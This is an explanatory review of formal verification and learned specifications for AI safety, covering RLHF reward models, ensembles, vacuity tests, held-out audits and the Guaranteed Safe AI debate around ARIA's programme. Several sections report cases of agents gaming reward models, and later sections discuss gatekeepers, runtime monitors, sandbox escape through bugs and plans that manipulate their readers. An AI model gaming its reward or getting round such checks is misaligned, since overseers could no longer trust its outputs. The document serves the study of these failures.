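A verifier alone cannot find a loophole in a learned specification, because it only searches for inputs on which the policy violates that specification. For example, if the specification relies on an obstacle detector that misses a glass door, a robot that drives at the door does not violate the specification. Finding the mistake requires another check, such as a person's judgement, another model or a test of the specification itself. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from reward models, because few researchers have tried them with formal proofs.

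### Learning the specification while the policy trains

Leike and colleagues proposed collecting feedback throughout training. People can then mark the hospital robot's first runs at glass doors as dangerous, and the developers can retrain the detector.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) kept training a reward model while an agent learned from its scores. People compared pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. When the team collected feedback only at the start, the agent exploited the reward model's weaknesses. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

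Online feedback reduces this problem but does not remove it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model in four rounds. At the start of each round, a much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, compared the latest model's answers. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and the results were best when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. But the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design they tried. Models that over-optimised early often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model.

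Learning from feedback also takes many comparisons, though fewer than it used to. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a reward model and a nine-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched the results of a standard method that used 200,000 collected in advance. Earlier online methods had collapsed after a number of batches, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Their judge was also a simulator, so it is unclear how much of the reduction would carry over to real people.

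Each update also creates more verification work, because a proof covers one policy and one specification. Seshia and colleagues note that verification must either account for later changes in a learning system or keep pace with them. Let G₁ be the set of states that the old specification accepts and G₂ the set that the new one accepts. If the policy has not changed, a proof that it stays in G₁ still holds for G₂ as long as G₂ contains all of G₁. But closing a loophole removes states from the accepted set, so the old proof is no longer enough. The verifier must also show that the policy never enters G₁ \ G₂, the newly rejected states. If the policy has changed as well, the verifier generally has to start again.

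At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 comparisons are enough for about 310 updates. If each proof took 22 hours, like the quadrotor proof described earlier, verifying after every update would take more than nine months. Developers would more likely run the full verification after training and repeat it after every later correction.

Feedback of this kind is also limited to what the policy has already done, so a loophole that the policy has not yet exploited stays open.

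### Searching for behaviour that a person would reject

Counterexample-guided learning alternates between a learner and a verifier, as in the training of certificate functions. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019) uses such a loop to train policies. The loop repairs the policy against a fixed specification, so any mistakes in the specification remain.

To repair the specification, developers need cases that the specification accepts but a person would reject. A program cannot recognise these cases, but it can choose candidates for people to review. The most useful candidates are those that training would favour.

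In the hospital robot example, the learned specification accepts 902 of the 1,000 routes, including two unsafe ones that are faster than any safe route. If a person reviews the accepted routes in random order, finding both mistakes takes about 600 judgements on average. If a program shows the fastest accepted route first, the person rejects the first two and approves the third. Three judgements are enough because the robot will then choose a safe route. The saving depends on the policy favouring the wrongly accepted routes, but those are also the mistakes that training is likely to exploit.

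*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) presents ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical runs and trains a reward model on people's judgements of them. In simulated experiments, this exposed reward hacking before the agent was deployed. The method needs a model that can generate realistic situations and predict what happens next, and a user who can tell whether the result is good. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, with the user reviewing what the agents find. They warned that this could require more data than developers can practically collect.

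*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applied the idea to specifications that a program can enforce exactly. Its agent plays Minecraft under instructions such as "sleep at night". A language model judges whether sequences of events obey the instruction, and a learning algorithm uses its answers to build an automaton like the one that tracked the office robot's rounds. People then correct the automaton by supplying sequences it gets wrong. The three rules studied needed eight, five and four corrections.

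The agent combines this automaton with another that describes how to do the task, and follows only sequences that both accept. In all five trials of the sleeping rule, it found a diamond and obeyed the rule. Two rival agents that write their own code never did both in the same trial, with or without an added check for the rule.

The guarantee is exact for the learned automata, but they may still misrepresent the instruction. A wrong correction produces a wrong rule, and no correction can mention something that has no symbol in the list of events. The search can also miss errors. When Chen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct task automata, simulated play exposed the fault 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore.

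### Requiring a proof for several specifications

Developers can also train several specifications and require the policy to satisfy all of them. The proof then shows that the policy stays in the intersection of the sets they accept, so a loophole in one specification is harmless if another rejects the behavior that the loophole allows.

How much this helps depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 2% of glass doors. The table compares two cases. In the first, the detectors' misses are all independent. In the second, the detectors all miss the same 1% of doors, perhaps because the training photos included no doors at dusk, and their other misses are independent.

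| Detectors | All miss the door, independent errors | All miss the door, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 3 in a billion | 1.00% |

When detectors share errors, the second detector provides nearly all the benefit, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 1%. Training makes this worse because, once the other loopholes are closed, a thorough search for fast routes will end at the doors that every detector misses.

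The detectors' agreement does not reveal the problem either. If all five report a clear corridor, the corridor may be clear, or all five may be wrong in the same way, and their outputs are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a general version of this for models that score answers. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, nobody can identify a shared error from the scores. They also give a formula for how many independent models a group of J models is worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

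J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two. In one test on real models, a group of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging several reward models helps, but less so when the models share the same pretraining (the general training before the human comparisons). They generated several summaries of a text and kept the one with the highest score. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining and to 90% when each had its own.

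But some faults appeared in every member of the ensemble. In the human feedback on a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the assistant was trained on the ensemble's scores, about half of its answers were lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit on mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but with enough training, accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising.

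A confidence set extends the idea from a few specifications to every specification that fits the human labels well enough. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true requirement, a proof for the whole set gives 95% confidence that the policy meets that requirement. This holds however strongly training has optimized the policy against the set, which makes it the strongest guarantee available here. It fails if the true requirement was never a candidate. In Brown and colleagues' driving test for values, for instance, every reward function was a weighted sum of known features. If people also care about something outside those features, no amount of data will bring the true requirement into the set.

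Caution also has drawbacks. If each of five detectors wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable states, together they may reject up to 15%, and the verifier will report counterexamples that are false alarms. If the confidence set is large, there may be no useful policy that satisfies every member.

### Testing for vacuous proofs

Some faults come from a specification that demands too little. If no input meets its precondition, for example, every network satisfies it, however bad.

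Engineers who check chip designs have dealt with such vacuous proofs for decades. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

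*LASA* (2025) sets out the standard test, which replaces one part of the rule with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part does not affect it. Two of these replacements are informative for the rule that a car must slow down whenever the detector g recognises a stop sign.

| Altered rule | What it means if the proof still passes |
|---|---|
| If g outputs "yes", then false | g never outputs "yes", so the original proof is vacuous |
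| If true, then the car slows down | the car slows down for every image, so g makes no difference |

If the first altered rule fails, the verifier returns an image on which g outputs "yes", but the image may be random noise. Developers should therefore also run g on real photographs of stop signs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a different check, which needs no policy and looks for parts of a rule that can never affect its result. For example, if a rule accepts any speed above 80, adding "or above 100" changes nothing.

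The specification must require performance as well as safety to exclude the robot that stays still. The loop in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) searches for a policy that satisfies the safety rule and performs within a set margin of an expert. The hospital robot's developers could require it to reach its target within two minutes from every starting position.

These tests require few resources, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers include vacuity checks as standard. It adds that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task.

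Vacuity tests cannot find an ordinary loophole, however. A robot that drives at glass doors can pass them if the rule's precondition often occurs and the robot meets the rule but fails its altered versions, and it can still arrive early. Developers can check whether the specification rejects a policy they know to be dangerous, but they first have to think of the danger, such as driving at glass doors.

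### Auditing against a specification that training never used

The last remedy is to train an additional specification, keep it out of the policy's training, and verify the finished policy against it, so the policy has had no chance to adapt to that specification's mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggested a similar approach for testing, in which a third party holds a secret test suite and a good score on it serves as a safety certificate.

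The held-out specification needs to be learned from different data as well as kept secret. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained models with two evaluators, one trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and the other a general language model that had not seen them. The second evaluator detected more reward hacking, which suggests that the first shared some of the reward models' errors.

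Even a good audit becomes less reliable if developers keep retraining until a policy passes, because this selects for a policy whose dangers the audit misses. Suppose a training method always produces a dangerous policy, and the held-out specification misses the danger 5% of the time. If the developers retrain after each failure and test against the same specification, and each new policy has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 23% after five attempts and 64% after 20.

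Afrin and Shihab derived a bound for the related problem of choosing the highest-scoring of K answers. If the scoring errors have variance v, average zero and are rarely extreme, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most:

√(2v ln K)

With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for ten candidates and 3.0 for 100, so the first few uses raise it the most. It still holds when the search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors on each new candidate remain just as small given everything the searcher has seen. That condition is hard to justify once developers use the audit's counterexamples to repair the policy, because the held-out specification has then become part of training.

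A learned specification becomes less reliable as developers adapt their policies to it. An outside body could slow this by limiting the number of attempts and reporting only "pass" or "fail", but developers would then have less information to help them fix a dangerous policy. Eventually somebody has to collect new labels and train a replacement specification.

### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | Human labour | Failures it addresses | Failures it can miss |
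|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | continuous feedback during training | loopholes the policy has begun to exploit | loopholes it has not yet reached |
| Counterexample search | a few judgements per mistake, if the search is good | loopholes that a search can reach before deployment | cases the simulator cannot produce or people cannot judge |
| Several specifications | none if they share data, otherwise new labels for each | mistakes particular to one model | mistakes that all of them share |
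| Vacuity and performance tests | a few hours of an engineer's time | vacuous proofs and idle policies | inaccurate specifications that demand enough |
| Held-out specification | a new, independent set of labels for each replacement | overfitting to the training specification | shared mistakes, and more of the rest after each use |

The labour required depends heavily on what people have to judge. Contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. At that speed, 20,000 comparisons would take roughly 17 to 28 hours. If people had to spend a minute reading two long answers for each comparison, the same number would take more than 330 hours.

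Vacuity tests are worth running first because they take little compute, but they catch only obvious failures. Finding a gap that all the models share, such as glass doors at dusk, requires evidence from outside their training data. Online feedback can provide that evidence once the robot approaches such a door. A counterexample search can provide it earlier if the simulator includes glass doors and dusk.

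## Can formal proofs cover today's most capable AI systems?

The largest network in the verification competitions has 138 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Researchers who want proofs about the most capable AI systems therefore mostly propose to prove that a system's outputs are safe, or that the software around it prevents certain kinds of harm, instead of proving anything about its weights. Critics answer that such a proof requires a mathematical model of the world and a definition of harm, and that nobody can supply either for the dangers that matter most.

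### What the advocates propose

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They wanted computer chips to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also require proofs, so an AI that had designed a virus could not get a machine to produce it.

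In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which his team automatically extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. As with the decision trees that imitate a policy, the proof covers the extracted program and not the network. Tegmark concluded that it should be illegal to sell artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell drugs without them. But regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, so the comparison supports requiring risk measurements at least as much as it supports requiring proofs.

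Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. The framework has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- **A safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
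- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

These are close to the environment, property and verifier that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry listed in 2017, but the world model also has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose engineers have three models of a chemical plant, with estimates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 5% for the yearly risk of a leak. If they can justify giving the models probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the overall risk is 0.63%. If they have no basis for such probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the guarantee has to hold under every model, so they can only promise that the risk is at most 5%.

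Each part can be weaker or stronger. At the weakest level of world model, the assumptions are only implicit in the AI's training data. Higher levels include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a probabilistic model that experts have audited, and a model that someone has proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A trained simulator raises the same difficulty as a learned specification. Verifiers range from ordinary testing to a formal proof of the stated bound.

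### Checking the output instead of the network

This approach doesn't depend on the size of the network. Suppose a language model proposes when to charge and discharge a 100 megawatt-hour (MWh) battery on a power grid over the next ten hours. In the world model, actual demand differs from the forecast by at most 2 MWh each hour, so after ten hours the charge can be at most 20 MWh away from the plan. If the plan keeps the charge between 20 and 80 MWh, the battery can't run empty or overfill during that time.

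A short program can check this with simple arithmetic. An unsafe plan fails the check however many parameters the language model has, and whether or not it was trying to cause a blackout. Developers can do the same with a system that acts continuously, as Zhu and colleagues did when they put a guard around a pendulum's controller.

As with any closed-loop proof, the guarantee can fail if its model of the environment is wrong, for instance if a cold spell adds 5 MWh of demand every hour. The proof also covers only the battery, not what the operator does if the language model sends a persuasive message along with the plan.

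### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build systems like this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it, and ARIA published the first plan in early 2024. Under this plan, frontier AI would do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a verified "gatekeeper", and the results would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams began work on quantitative guarantees for particular applications.

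ARIA dropped much of this plan in late 2025, when it cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills without ARIA's help. The agency moved the £18 million for the cancelled work to software tools for modelling and proof.

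Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The programme cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives as one reason that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can use without it. Ammann adds in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

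ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the projects run in eight-week sprints so teams can keep adjusting their goals to what AI can do.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. Theory teams have been defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their intended output as a single dissertation-length definition. Another team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled the processes mathematically. ARIA does not yet list a finished system with a safety proof among the results of the programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

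### The case against

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by advocates, identifies a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson mainly argues that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers have no proofs about how complex machines will behave in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the design of a computer system that helped it land, but this didn't rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. According to one analysis he cites, programming accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%.

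Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a proof could show that the risk from a DNA synthesis machine stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation followed one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the human body would also need data about the body's starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

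In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and likens the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Other harms have no agreed definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so whether a chatbot has produced misinformation may depend on what its user does with the answer. Harmlessness is hard to define even when a program affects only other computers. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory concerns only that program, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, a verifier would need a model of that database and of everything else the program might contact.

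### How the advocates reply

Dickson says the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now leads science and technology for ARIA's programme, calls this inaccurate because the specification can be a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on how likely a harmful outcome is, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they wrote of making sure that an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

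Allowing for probabilities answers only part of the objection. A proof might show that the risk is one in a million, assuming the world model is right. But if there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the total risk could be just over 1%, and a more precise proof would hardly lower it.

Another reply is that a world model can be inaccurate as long as it includes everything that could really happen. It may also include impossible things, as do the relaxations that verifiers use for networks. The battery model is of this kind, because it limits how much demand changes without modeling why.

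This works when the limits can be fairly tight. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology. To be reliable, it would have to include every reaction a reader might have to a chatbot's answer. Almost any useful answer could then lead to harm somewhere in the model, and only a chatbot that stays silent would pass. A commenter in the same discussion called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". The objection is that the proof would fail for every system worth using, not that it would be wrong.

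Omohundro proposes designing systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He adds that physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter. But engineers can rarely calculate what they need from those laws. For most materials and machines, they use approximations tested by experiment in particular conditions, and a proof that starts from such an approximation has the same limits.

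Advocates also plan for the world model to be wrong. Ammann wants software to check whether observations are consistent with the world model while a system is running. A guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. Cheng and colleagues needed a monitor for Audi's driving network for this reason. One critic's argument that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee therefore seems too strong.

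Dickson also pointed out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them or a different one. Ammann, on the other side of the debate, lists this among the questions the programme still has to answer.

### What AI has changed

Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but doubted that it would transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived. AI theorem proving has since improved quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had started a multi-year project to produce such a proof.

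Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs assume that the computer behaves like a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They cover the compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

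The proofs are far too long for people to read. Smith (2026) gives their length in the title of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project. But people don't have to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof a language model writes, and the model has to try again.

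### Is the specification now the main constraint?

The specification for the 123 libraries was easy to write because "does not crash" means the same thing for a program that decodes images as for one that reads fonts, and the test programs already existed. The proofs took more work, but AI has greatly reduced that work.

Somebody has to write down any requirement that is particular to one program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but others report the same. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a team that verified cryptographic protocols found that the definitions and statements people must trust were harder to write than the proofs. The effort was still worthwhile because it exposed an error in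 30 pages of mathematics. One protocol had a weaker privacy property than the team had claimed.

*Who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. Its author then tested it with Claude's help. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The tests found two bugs, both in places the proofs didn't cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

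The specification language can also limit what a proof covers. Wayne (2026) makes this point about TLA+, a popular language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time, in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Each temporal-logic formula in TLA+ describes a single run. Checking that a password never influences what an outsider sees means comparing two runs with different passwords, so developers have to express that rule indirectly.

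Verified software faces other obstacles besides specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also calls for tools that fit into programmers' normal work, and suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. But for the harms Dickson discusses, the obstacle has always been the lack of a specification and a world model, and more efficient proof search does not provide them.

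### Why a proof about software is not a proof about its author

The proofs of the 123 libraries cover only the code, not anything Claude does next. The same model could write ransomware along with a correct proof that the ransomware never crashes. A checker would accept the proof because the property "does not crash" doesn't restrict whose files the program encrypts.

Proofs about the network itself remain much harder than proofs about code. Programmers write code in parts that each have a definite job, so a proof can follow the reasons why the code works, but training doesn't produce a similar explanation of how a network works. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both the library proofs and the earlier compact proofs about small transformers.

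Verified software can still make AI systems safer. If the software that confines an AI agent has a correct proof, the agent can't escape through a bug of the kind the proof excludes. Ammann points to a US defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that such software can't replace work on the safety of the AI itself. Ammann partly agrees. Her programme assumes that AI agents can help without people having to trust them blindly, but she writes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

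### Where the two sides disagree

Most people on both sides now accept that AI can find proofs and that verified software is useful. They disagree about whether a world model can be conservative enough to be true and still precise enough to allow useful work outside a computer. A good test would be to deploy a system such as a grid controller with a published limit on its failure rate. If failures stayed below the limit for years, including under conditions nobody had planned for, sceptics would have reason to change their minds. Repeated failures caused by things missing from the model would count against the advocates. ARIA's cybersecurity projects can't provide such evidence, though its cancelled round of physical projects might have.

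They also disagree about how much work could go through a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds thinks restricting AI to verified tools would be uncompetitive. The critic who asked about psychology also wanted an estimate of the share of economically valuable work that formal checks could cover, but nobody seems to have published one. A program can check grid schedules and compression libraries, but mostly can't check legal advice or teaching. If the share is small, companies will have a strong incentive to bypass the gatekeeper.

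The last disagreement is about what a very capable system could do without violating its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the fact that no system can do what is provably impossible. Critics worry about harm that the specification permits, such as a plan that passes every check but manipulates the person who reads it. Red-teamers could gather evidence by instructing a strong model to cause a specific harm using only outputs that the verifier accepts. ARIA's 2026 funding call included a track for adversarial evaluation, which may show how well verified software withstands attack. A similar test for outputs that influence people would first require a specification of manipulation.
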